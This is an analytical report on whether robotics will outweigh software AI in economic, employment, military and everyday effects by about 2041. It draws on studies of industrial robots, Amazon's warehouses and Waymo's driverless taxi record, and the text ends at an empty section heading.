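# Will robotics be the most consequential result of recent AI progress by about 2041?

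## The claim and how it could be judged

Robotics is the branch of engineering that builds machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically. Most industrial robots repeat movements that engineers programmed in advance, and they need little or no artificial intelligence (AI). The progress that made AI famous was in large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. These programs learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text or code. Some economists, journalists and technologists now expect the same kind of learning to have its largest effects in machines that do physical work. If they are right, robots will be the most consequential result of recent AI progress, ahead of chatbots and all other software, and the effects should be plain by about 2041.

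Companies often call AI that controls a machine in the physical world "physical AI", while researchers often call it "embodied AI". The other candidate for the most consequential result is software AI, whose output is text, code, images or actions on a computer.

### What a robot is, and why robots are hard

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) describes a robot as an engineered object that can sense itself or its surroundings and produce physical effects. A controller, which is a computer running a control program, turns readings from sensors such as cameras, force gauges and joint-angle meters into commands. Actuators, mostly electric motors and the grippers they drive, carry out the commands. The sensors then take new readings and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times a second. The controller must produce the right commands on time, because an arm that detects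 a person close by must stop very quickly.

Stanford's list of robots includes self-driving cars, drones and the surgical instruments that a surgeon operates from a console. A narrower definition of a robot, as a machine that senses and acts without a person steering each movement, suits a question about AI better. It includes self-driving cars and some drones but excludes the surgical instruments.

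In the older way of making a controller, an engineer works out the movement beforehand by specifying the angle each joint should have at each moment. The controller then pushes the motor harder the further the joint is from that angle. This works very well when the part on the conveyor is where the engineer assumed it would be, but it can fail when the part is elsewhere. General Motors ran into this problem in the 1980s, when its chairman, Roger Smith, planned a factory without workers in Saginaw, Michigan. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*, the robots could not tell car models apart, and they failed at fitting bumpers and at painting.

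A learning robot gets its controller from examples. People steer a robot remotely through a task many times (teleoperation), or a simulated robot practises by trial and error. A neural network gradually adjusts its parameters, which are millions of internal numbers, until it produces suitable movements from sensor readings. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids (robots with roughly human form), reports that one learned network of 10 million parameters replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for balance and stability (cited in Candelon and Asséo, 2026, *The jagged frontier gets a body*). Equations can't describe what a humanoid should do in many of its tasks, but learning has not made the older method obsolete. Daniela Rus, who directs the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics* that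 equations are still the best path wherever they can describe what the machine should do.

Training examples for robots are scarce, though. The internet holds an enormous amount of text but almost no records of what a hand feels when it turns a key. Stanford Emerging Technology Review compares the roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train one of Meta's language models with the about one million episodes (recorded attempts at a task) in the largest shared robot dataset. The units differ, so the ratio means little, but the gap is real. China is spending heavily to close it. By some estimates in The Economist, up to 70% of the humanoids made there in the first half of 2026, around 13,000 machines, may have gone to centres that use them to produce training data.

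In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and the reverse, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to people because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and less refined. The contrast is sharper now, since AI can solve very hard mathematical problems while robots still struggle to make a bed.

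The paradox also applies within robotics. At a Beijing competition in August 2026, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with 21.5 for the previous year's winner, then crashed into the barrier because it could not stop. In *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that executives at a conference regarded backflips as a misleading sign of progress and door handles as closer to the real difficulty. Rus explains that tasks involve forces as well as movement, and that robots are easier to train when they touch little, which is why there are so many videos of them dancing.

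Moravec's paradox is a summary of experience and could stop holding. A great deal of physical work has not been automated because it is hard for machines, so much would change if it stopped being hard. The same difficulty is also a reason to doubt that this will happen by any particular year.

People who expect slow progress usually point to some mix of six bottlenecks: training data, dexterity (the skilled handling of varied objects with control over force and slip), reliability, cost, the time it takes to manufacture robots and their parts in quantity, and regulation, especially of machines that work near the public. Reliability matters because a robot that succeeds nine times in ten still needs somebody standing by.

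### Who makes the claim

The economic version of the claim comes from the Financial Times columnist Tej Parikh (2026), in *الروبوتات وليست الدردشة الآلية يمكنها تحقيق مكاسب الذكاء الاصطناعي* (roughly, "Robots, not chatbots, can deliver AI's gains"). Rich countries have service economies, so their attention and money go to AI for mental tasks. Parikh thinks the bigger economic gain is probably in the physical world, especially in factories. Manufacturers complain of labour shortages, populations are ageing, and immigration is politically contentious. A factory is also a closed place that its owner can arrange around machines, unlike a road or a hospital. Parikh's argument does not depend on humanoids, and Parikh prefers specialised robots that are faster and more precise than people and have more endurance.

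The Economist's *Pripremite se, stižu roboti. Sve će se promijeniti* (2026) ("Get ready, the robots are coming. Everything will change") appeared in November 2026; the title given here is from the translation in the Croatian daily Jutarnji list. Its central claim is that any discussion of how AI will change the economy is incomplete unless it gives general-purpose robots an important place. This is weaker than Parikh's claim, because a discussion could do that and still put software first. But the magazine has a much more ambitious kind of robot in mind. *Za 5-15 lat na rynek wejdą domowe roboty?* (2026), PCh24.pl's Polish summary of the cover article, says household humanoids will reach the American market in 5 to 15 years and have economic effects that last for decades.

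These writers' points make a stronger case together than separately. As Rus told Parikh, most working hours still go into moving physical things, so most of the labour that machines could replace or extend is physical. AI has barely touched this work. As recently as January 2025, Rus (2025) wrote in *To Interact With the Real World, AI Will Gain Physical Intelligence* that the new models had largely stayed in the digital world. Now engineers are applying the techniques behind language models to robots, advanced AI may soon speed up robot engineering, and prices are falling. The average cost of a Chinese humanoid dropped 72% in two years, according to figures from The Economist reported by PCh24.pl. If all this continues, physical labour becomes cheap. Firms then lose their reason to move production abroad for lower wages, many products cost much less, and jobs disappear even in services that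 had long resisted automation.

The claim is weakest on timing. Rus told Parikh that language models might bring faster gains in the near term and that physical AI could "in theory" bring larger ones in the long run. The two sides mostly disagree about whether fifteen years is long enough to count as the long run, and Parikh's examples don't settle it. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, reported assembly cycles up to 30% faster with self-adjusting robot arms, and an Amazon trial cut the travel time of warehouse robots by 10%. Candelon helped run a 2023 experiment in which consultants using the language model GPT-4 finished suitable tasks 25% faster, so on figures like these robots are not ahead of software.

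Many of the most confident statements come from people with a financial stake in the outcome. Candelon and Asséo call physical AI "the real AI revolution", and their article discloses that Asséo invests in the field and helps to sell the robots of one company it names. Jensen Huang, who has called physical AI the next wave, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the market for AI that moves things will dwarf the market for AI that writes. Associated Press' *'Godmother of AI' and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) describes founders attracting investors by turning to "world models", systems that learn how objects move and respond. These financial interests don't refute the argument, but they are a good reason to be careful with the predicted dates.

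On the other side, the Financial Times' *AI does not mean the robots are coming* describes Pepper, a humanoid robot that drew hundreds of millions in investment before production ended in 2021 after 27,000 units. The column predicts that AI will change cars long before it produces androids. Since a driverless car is a robot, this objection applies more to humanoids than to robotics as a whole. Mulgan (2026), in *Robots are questions as well as answers*, objects more broadly that although more than four million robots work in industry, the gap between promise and achievement is still wide a century after the word "robot" entered the language.

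### Four measures of "most consequential"

Most of these writers have in mind economic output, meaning how much more the world produces than it would have otherwise. Parikh's factories could add only so much by this measure, because manufacturing contributes a little over a tenth of American GDP, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review. If robots raised productivity by 30% in every American factory, the direct gain would be about 0.1 × 0.3, or 3% of GDP, spread over however many years it took. The gain would be larger in a country with more industry, or if cheap robots led companies to move factories back to the country. Still, for robots to rank first on output, it seems they would have to be The Economist's general-purpose machines, working in construction, shops and care, or else speed up the building of more robots.

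Jobs and wages can move differently from output. An article from the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) gives the example of the Industrial Revolution, which looks much bleaker decade by decade than over centuries because of how the gains were shared. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that the workers whose tasks today's robots can perform are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid, and that over the past 50 years wages and employment fell more in jobs more exposed to robots. So robots might add modestly to output and still affect the wages of drivers and warehouse workers more than software does. In the same study, however, software can do a wider range of work than robots can. Robots or language models can do tasks that fill about 80% of working time, and robots account for only 34 points of that.

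GDP hardly reflects military and political power. A cheap drone that destroys an expensive vehicle adds almost nothing to output but may decide a battle. In Ukraine, electronic jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators, and one response is to use drones that navigate or recognise targets on their own. Jamming is therefore turning remote-controlled machines into robots, as defined above. Robotics may have its best chance of an early lead in military and political power, although software AI also has military uses, in intelligence and hacking. Power also has an industrial side. China's latest five-year plan includes a strategic shift towards embodied AI, and Parikh wants Western governments to see robots as a way to make critical supplies at home.

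The last measure, daily life, covers what people do and whom they deal with from morning to night. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids make the beds and carry the coffee while the staff have time to talk to residents. They add that this will stay fiction unless the robots are safe. For now, software is far ahead of robotics on this measure. People already use language models to manage their days, while Mulgan owns no robots and suspects that the reader doesn't either.

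There is no common unit for comparing a percentage point of GDP, the loss of an occupation and a lost war, so any verdict has to specify which measure it uses. Calling robotics "most consequential" without qualification would require it to lead on most of the four measures.

### The period

The period, from about 2026 to 2041, is just long enough to cover the dates proponents give, while sceptics give later ones. Candelon and Asséo expect robots to handle parts on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and give general help at home within 10 to 15. A partner at the consultancy McKinsey (2026) expects that by 2040 robots will switch tasks within hours of watching others do them.

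Only effects that have happened by 2041 count. A capable household robot that goes on sale in 2040 would have about a year to have an effect. According to the IMF article, steam, electricity and computing all needed new ways of organising work before they delivered their full benefits.

### Who gets the credit

If a language model reads an order, plans the steps and steers an arm that packs the box, it is unclear whether to credit robotics or software. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues for software. It claims that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand spatial reasoning and physical prediction. If so, robots are one more thing that software AI learns to use. In practice, Figure's control system combines the two. One layer reasons and plans in unfamiliar situations,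 another turns perception into actions such as grasping, and a third keeps the machine upright. The planning layer might come almost unchanged from a software model, while the balancing layer is useful only in a body.

In the rest of this report, an effect counts toward robotics when a robot does physical work that robots without recent AI could not have done, or could not have done as cheaply, whatever kind of model controls the robot. An effect counts toward software AI when the AI's output is information, and people or older machines do any physical work that follows.

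The packing arm therefore counts for robotics, and so does a driverless taxi. If a language model designs a better robot joint, the hours it saves engineers count for software, and the work the improved robots later do counts for robotics. A medicine that a model designs and technicians make counts for software. A welding arm on a fixed program counts for neither. This exclusion affects the statistics a good deal, because conventional automation accounts for much of what industrial robots do. China installed 354,000 of them in 2025, 59% of the world total.

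This rule is generous to robotics because it credits robots with the benefits of intelligence that companies developed for other purposes. A critic could instead compare what would be lost if robot hardware stayed at its 2026 level while the models improved with what would be lost if the models stayed at that level while the hardware improved. That test is fairer in principle, but nobody can run it. For the packing arm, it would probably show that both advances were necessary, and in such cases ranking them means little.

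## Factory and warehouse robots: the effects measured so far

Robots have worked in factories for decades, long enough for economists to measure how they affected output, jobs and wages. These estimates give a base rate for the effect of adding more robots if AI changes nothing important about them. About 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation is a trade body that surveys robot suppliers every year. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025. China installed 59% of them, followed by the United States with almost 38,500 and Japan with about 36,200.

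Electronics, car making, and metal and machinery received about 72% of China's new robots, according to the federation's figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Factories in these industries are structured environments, where little happens unexpectedly.

The world's stock of industrial robots has more than doubled in seven years, and if it grows 9% a year it would reach about 20 million by 2041. The International Federation of Robotics expects yearly installations to rise to 806,000 by 2029, or roughly 7.5% a year. It mentions AI and easier programming as reasons for growth, but it does not forecast a sudden jump. These figures cover only industrial robots, so a boom in driverless taxis or household machines would not appear in them.

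### Productivity in 17 countries

When Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels began their research, economists had argued a great deal about robots but had almost no systematic evidence. Their paper *Robots at work* (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. According to their earlier summary, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015), the data combine robot counts with a European database of output, hours and wages, and cover 14 industries, mostly in manufacturing but also including agriculture and utilities.

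Simply comparing industries that have many robots with those that have few would be misleading, because a flourishing industry can afford more robots. The working paper *Robots at Work* (2015) therefore uses an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many robots an industry buys but should not affect its productivity in any other way. The instrument is "replaceability", the share of an industry's work made up of tasks that robots can do. As robots improve, industries with many such tasks should buy more of them, whether or not business is good. The method fails if those industries were changing for some other reason, for example because routine assembly was moving abroad.

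Graetz and Michaels estimate that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or growth in output per hour worked. This compounds to a little over 5% over the 14 years studied. Robots also lowered product prices. They did not significantly reduce total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell. If robots made the same contribution every year from 2026 to 2041, output per hour would be almost 6% higher by the end than without them. That would be a substantial gain, though probably too small to make robotics the most consequential result of AI.

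### Jobs and wages in the United States

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied places instead of countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are local labour markets, and followed employment and wages in each from 1990 to 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they calculated how exposed a zone was from the industries it had:

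exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs × robot penetration in that industry)

Robot penetration is the number of robots an industry added per thousand workers, minus the number it would have added just to keep pace with its output. The formula is (M₁ − M₀)/L − g × M₀/L, where M₀ and M₁ are the numbers of robots at the start and end, L is the industry's workforce in thousands in 1990, and g is the growth of its output. If half of a town's jobs are in an industry with a penetration of eight and the other half are in industries that use no robots, the town's exposure is 0.5 × 8 = 4. Actual exposure was below 0.7 in many parts of the country and between five and ten in some parts of Texas and the old industrial belt.

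The effects of robots are hard to separate from everything else that happened to American factory towns in those years, above all competition from China. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. An American carmaker might buy robots because a union has pushed up wages or because Detroit is in recession, but neither event would explain why Swedish factories buy them. The adoption measured in Europe should therefore mostly reflect better robots. They calculated each zone's mix of industries from employment in 1970, before modern robots could have affected it.

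They then tested other explanations. Zones that later had high exposure to robots had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990. Within manufacturing, the industries that added the most robots tended to be those where Chinese imports grew less (a correlation of −0.39), so the robot measure was not just capturing the effect of Chinese competition. They found no similar harm to jobs from investment in computers or other capital. The results held without the car industry, which used 38% of all robots. Leaving out the ten most exposed zones, including Detroit and Saginaw, raised the estimated employment loss by more than a quarter. The estimates would still be wrong if an unmeasured shock had hit the same industries in Europe and America at the same time.

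Acemoglu and Restrepo find that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops and construction that disappeared because factory workers had less to spend. The national effect is smaller, at about 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42% of wages, or 3.3 jobs per robot, because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of how zones trade.

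The United States installed 38,500 robots in 2025. At 3.3 jobs lost per robot, that gives a rough base rate of about 127,000 jobs lost a year, less than 0.1% of American employment. The true figure would be lower because some new robots replace old ones. Fifteen such years would remove a little over 1% of jobs, which would badly hurt the most exposed towns but hardly show in the national statistics.

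### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find that robots raise productivity. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, industries that added more robots produced more value, while workers' share of that value fell by 0.8 percentage points for each extra robot per thousand workers. The studies differ on how robots affected wages and the amount of work. Graetz and Michaels report in their 2015 summary that robots raised wages and had no significant effect on total hours, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo find that both wages and employment fell.

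The results may differ partly because the studies compare different things. If a car plant replaces its welders with robots, the remaining staff may well earn more, and a comparison of industries will show a rise in wages. A comparison of places also includes the welders who now earn less elsewhere and the restaurant that lost their business. Countries may also differ in how well displaced workers find new jobs, which a study of the United States alone can't show. Anthropic's 2026 study found that wages and employment fell more over fifty years in jobs more exposed to robots, which is closer to Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings.

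### Amazon's warehouses

Both founding studies cover years only up to 2007, before robots spread through warehouses. Amazon entered robotics in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems. It deployed its millionth robot in June 2025 and now uses robots at more than 300 sites. Amazon says robots help with 75% of its orders worldwide, but that help may be very small, since the figure presumably includes orders for which a robot carried the goods only part of the way.

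Robots have taken over carrying more completely than any other task. Amazon's robots can lift up to 1,250 pounds (about 570 kilograms). Robot arms do some of the sorting. At a warehouse in Mt. Juliet, Tennessee, that Fortune (2024) visited, arms in a fenced-off area picked up parcels one at a time by suction and placed them on low wheeled robots. These robots drove the parcels to the exit docks, where people loaded the trucks.

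Taking individual items from crowded shelves is much harder, because the items vary and the robot has to push some aside without damaging them. Amazon's Vulcan robot does some of this work. According to Amazon, it handles the top rows, about eight feet up, and the rows just above the floor. Amazon says this spares its staff ladders and bending, which is probably true, but people still do the picking at the most convenient heights in between.

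New robot designs do not always stay in use. In October 2025 Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms. By February 2026 Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations, though it planned to keep using the underlying technology, according to a note added that month to the original announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). Amazon builds its own robots and controls the buildings they work in, so few companies are better placed to make such a system succeed.

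Most of the recent AI in these warehouses was added to robots that already worked without it. DeepFleet, the model behind the 10% improvement in robot travel that Parikh cites, directs traffic. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that Amazon trained it on millions of hours of unlabelled data from its warehouses to predict where robots will get in each other's way. Better predictions reduce waiting, but travel is only part of the cost of an order. In June 2026 Amazon presented a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

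In December 2026, Amazon was reportedly running a robot model with 62 billion parameters on about 500 robots. The model is about 6,000 times larger than the network that balances Figure's humanoid. But 500 robots are only about 0.05% of a fleet of one million, so most of what Amazon's robots do is still conventional automation.

Amazon's account of the effect on jobs is optimistic. Its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, uses eight kinds of robotic system. It has ten times as many robots as other sites and needs 30% more people in maintenance, reliability and engineering, according to the company's figures in Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*. When Fortune (2025) asked whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might later need fewer, Brady, a leader of Amazon's robotics work, answered "not less". He expects robots to bring in more orders, which will create more errors and unusual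 cases for people to handle.

This could be true of a single warehouse and still be consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings. Brady also expects sales per employee to rise, so each sale would need less labour. Total employment then depends on how fast sales grow and whether they replace sales at shops that employ more people for the same revenue. Layoffs would be a poor measure of the effect on jobs, because Amazon could shrink its workforce by replacing fewer of the workers who leave. Quartz cites an estimate by a workers' advocacy group that the company's staff turnover is twice the industry average.

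### Whether the past is a fair guide

Engineers programmed most of the robots in these studies for a single task in a place arranged around it. AI might change the economic effect of robots as well as their number, and the model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper helps to show how. In the model, production consists of many tasks, some of which robots can do. When robots take over another task, the people who did it lose that work (the displacement effect). The firm's costs also fall, so customers buy more, which creates demand for labour in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect).

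Whether a robot removes more work than it creates depends on how much money it saves. A robot that does a task for 95% of the labour cost displaces the worker and benefits almost nobody, but at 20% of the cost, the savings can create more work than the robot took away. The fall in American employment suggests that robots before 2007 were only somewhat cheaper than the workers they replaced. Much cheaper robots could raise output far more than the old estimates imply, and might even raise employment.

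In the model, it also matters whether robots take over new tasks or get better at the ones they already do. Improvement at existing tasks displaces nobody in the model and always raises wages and employment. DeepFleet seems to be an example, while Vulcan takes over work that people did before. A forecast based on "more AI in robots" would need to specify which kind. The simple version of the model also starts from an economy with almost no robots, where people have plenty of other tasks to move to, so we can't learn much from it about a world in which robots do nearly everything.

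Cost is another reason to expect the future to differ from the past. The robots in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data sold for about $44,000 to $88,000, but around two-thirds of the full cost of using one went to local specialists who installed, programmed and maintained it. At that ratio, a $60,000 robot came with about $120,000 of services. A robot that could learn a new task from a few demonstrations would reduce the cost of those services, even if the machine itself became no cheaper. Smaller firms that change products often would gain the most, since they can't spread the cost of programming over years of identical work.

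But cheaper programming doesn't remove the other causes of delay. American industry took from the early 1990s to the late 2000s to go from about 0.4 robots per thousand workers to 1.4, and Amazon took 13 years to reach its millionth robot. The old estimates are probably a reasonable guide to car and electronics plants, where conventional robots already do much of the work they are suited to, but they are a poor guide to building sites, shops and care homes, where these robots could do so little that economists had almost no effect to measure.

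## Driverless taxis: two decades from demonstration to service

Public roads are the first place outside factories and warehouses where large numbers of robots, running on partly learned software, have worked among ordinary people. The record of their development is unusually complete because American companies have to report crashes and regulators publish recalls. It is the best available evidence of how long a robot takes to go from a convincing demonstration to a service people use.

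### From a desert race to a taxi service

In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The course was about 140 miles long, and the best vehicle covered just over seven. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, already used some machine learning. Its laser scanners identified flat ground just ahead, and its software used those readings to learn what drivable ground looked like in images from a camera with a longer range. In 2007 six vehicles completed a third race, held on the streets of a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic rules among cars with human drivers.

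Driverless taxis took another 13 years to reach the public after 2007, when a spectator could reasonably have thought that only details remained. Google began its self-driving project, now the separate company Waymo, in 2009, and in 2015 it sent a blind man through Austin alone in one of its cars. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, in a limited way, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

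It took 13 years to get from robots driving in staged traffic to a taxi service open to the public, and six more to reach the present scale. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver between 2021 and 2024 and had reached a total of 271 million by June 2026, so about four-fifths of those miles came in the last 18 months.

### Why the last step took so long

The enormous variety of rare situations held the companies up more than ordinary driving did. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. A recall of this kind usually means a software update. In May 2026 Waymo recalled the software again because on faster roads the cars might slow down for a flooded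 lane without stopping. Human learners also meet few of these situations, but they can usually work out what to do from general knowledge of buses and water.

Rare events also make safety slow to prove. Suppose human driving causes r deaths per mile. An equally dangerous fleet has a probability of about e^(−rn) of driving n miles without a death, and this falls to 5% when rn is about 3. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so n is about 250 million miles. A company would have to drive that far without a death, and strictly speaking without changing the software, to be 95% confident that its cars cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers do. Waymo still publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles.

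Mapping also slows expansion. Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped, as analysts told Quartz (2026). A detailed map gives the software the expected positions of lanes and signals, so it can focus on detecting whatever is different. But the company has to map each new city, and a flood or a row of traffic cones can suddenly make the map wrong. Waymo's interim remedy for the flooding problem was to revise its maps and tighten its limits on driving in bad weather.

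The cars also depend on people. When the software can't interpret a situation, it sends a question to a remote worker, who supplies information while the car keeps driving itself. This usually works well, but it can fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The software could treat these as stop signs, but it sometimes asked for confirmation first, and so many requests arrived together that waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks (2026) concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Waymo had too few people on duty. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open. Brooks, a roboticist who has tracked his own forecasts about self-driving cars since 2018, expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxi services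 make money.

Driverless taxis also need regulators' permission. Waymo's cars operate without human supervision only under certain conditions, which the company and its regulators widen gradually. Waymo enters a new city through closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). One accident can undo years of this progress. Cruise, which General Motors owned, was ahead of Waymo in San Francisco until one of its cars dragged a person whom a human driver had just hit. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later.

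### How safe the cars are

Waymo calculates that over 271 million miles, its cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is an 82% reduction, or 841 fewer such crashes. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less frequent.

Waymo's crash figures come from the reports it must send to NHTSA, and include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human figures come from police records and estimates of total mileage in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on surface streets only. Waymo weights the human rate towards the districts where its own cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Even without this last adjustment, the human rate would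 be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.6, and the reduction would still be 74%.

The human average includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. A sober professional driver in a new car would be harder to beat, but Waymo says no public data are good enough for a comparison with taxis. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the difference. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Some of the rear-end crashes were presumably human drivers hitting a Waymo, which better software can only partly prevent.

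Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the answer, though its method was published in a peer-reviewed journal and anyone can download the data. The IIHS study is a better check. The institute took the crash reports that all the driverless car companies filed from 2021 to 2024, and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes. Of the remaining 736, it kept the 22% that it judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The second figure is almost the same as Waymo's own. The institute still relied on Waymo for the mileage, and it could not calculate a rate for any other company because the others don't publish their mileage.

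The evidence is strong that these cars are much safer than the average driver on city streets. However, none of the cities gets much snow, and the 82% and 95% figures don't cover freeways.

### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated the software and began to resume freeway rides on 25 June.

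The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next day one of its cars tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to the public. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

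On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no fix by the end of the month other than keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision that occurred after a car obeyed an officer's signals, and Waymo had already updated the software on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) also reports that NHTSA has reopened the matter of school buses, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo installed its remedy.

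The ban is consistent with the safety figures, because they exclude freeways and nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. If the fleet was still driving about four million miles a week, as it was in March, the 11 incidents came to about one for every two million miles. That is more than two lifetimes of human driving, by Waymo's estimate, although the rate per mile of freeway must be higher. But the fleet still averaged one incident every four days, and a fleet ten times as large would have almost three a day at the same rate. Unless an error becomes rarer per mile as the fleet grows, regulators and the public will see it more often. With both the school buses and the roadworks, a software update seemed to solve the problem but didn't, which suggests that the cars learned something narrower than the rule their engineers intended.

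### How small the service still is

Waymo's total mileage grew by 50.7 million miles between March and June 2026, a rate of about 200 million a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is around 0.006%, or one mile in 16,000. Its share of trips is similar. Waymo provides half a million rides a week, or 26 million a year. If the average American car trip is about ten miles long, Americans take some 320 billion trips a year, or about 12,000 for every Waymo ride. The service seems bigger than this partly because three in ten of its miles from April to June were in the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the technology industry is based.

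Waymo's small share of American driving could grow quickly. If its mileage doubled every year, it would reach 1% of the total in late 2033 and 10% in early 2037, which would be a large effect well before 2041. But at the present mileage per car, even 1% would take well over half a million cars, and Waymo would have to keep finding cities and roads where its software is good enough.

### Will other robots take as long?

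If household robots in 2026 are about where Stanley was in 2005, and they follow the same path, the first small public service will start in 2041. Almost all of their effects would then come after the period this report covers.

Other robots may have a harder time than cars did. A car mainly has to avoid touching things, so it doesn't face the problem of force that Rus described. Roads have painted lanes and written rules, which kitchens lack. Cars were also mature machines before anyone automated them, whereas engineers are still working on robot hands. Safety may be harder to prove too. Governments have counted car crashes and miles driven for decades, but nobody knows how often human carers drop something or hurt someone.

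Other robots could move from demonstration to service faster than driverless taxis did, because their developers can start with better methods. Google's project began before neural networks became good at recognising images, so its engineers spent some of those two decades waiting for or inventing techniques that a robotics company can now use from the start. Waymo's recent growth, from four cities in 2024 to at least 13 areas in 2026, fits this argument.

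Many tasks are also much less dangerous than driving. If a warehouse arm drops a parcel, it damages only the parcel, and the arm can usually stop safely when its software can't determine what to do, whereas a car that stops on a freeway creates a new hazard. Showing that the arm is reliable enough therefore takes less testing. After about 3,000 picks without a failure, which might take a day or two, a company can be 95% confident that the arm fails less than once in 1,000 picks, by the same arithmetic as for road deaths. The company can also put the arm to work without a city's permission while it still makes mistakes, and collect training data from those mistakes.

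Robots that work behind a fence or with goods that are cheap to replace therefore seem likely to follow the faster path, although harmless surroundings don't guarantee success, and Amazon withdrew Blue Jay within months. For robots that work near children, patients or traffic, better methods will probably save more time in building a capable machine than in showing that it is safe. Even if the whole process took half as long as it did for cars, a household robot at Stanley's stage today would reach its first paying customers around 2033 or 2034, leaving seven or eight years for it to spread before 2041.

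## Robot foundation models: learning many tasks from demonstrations

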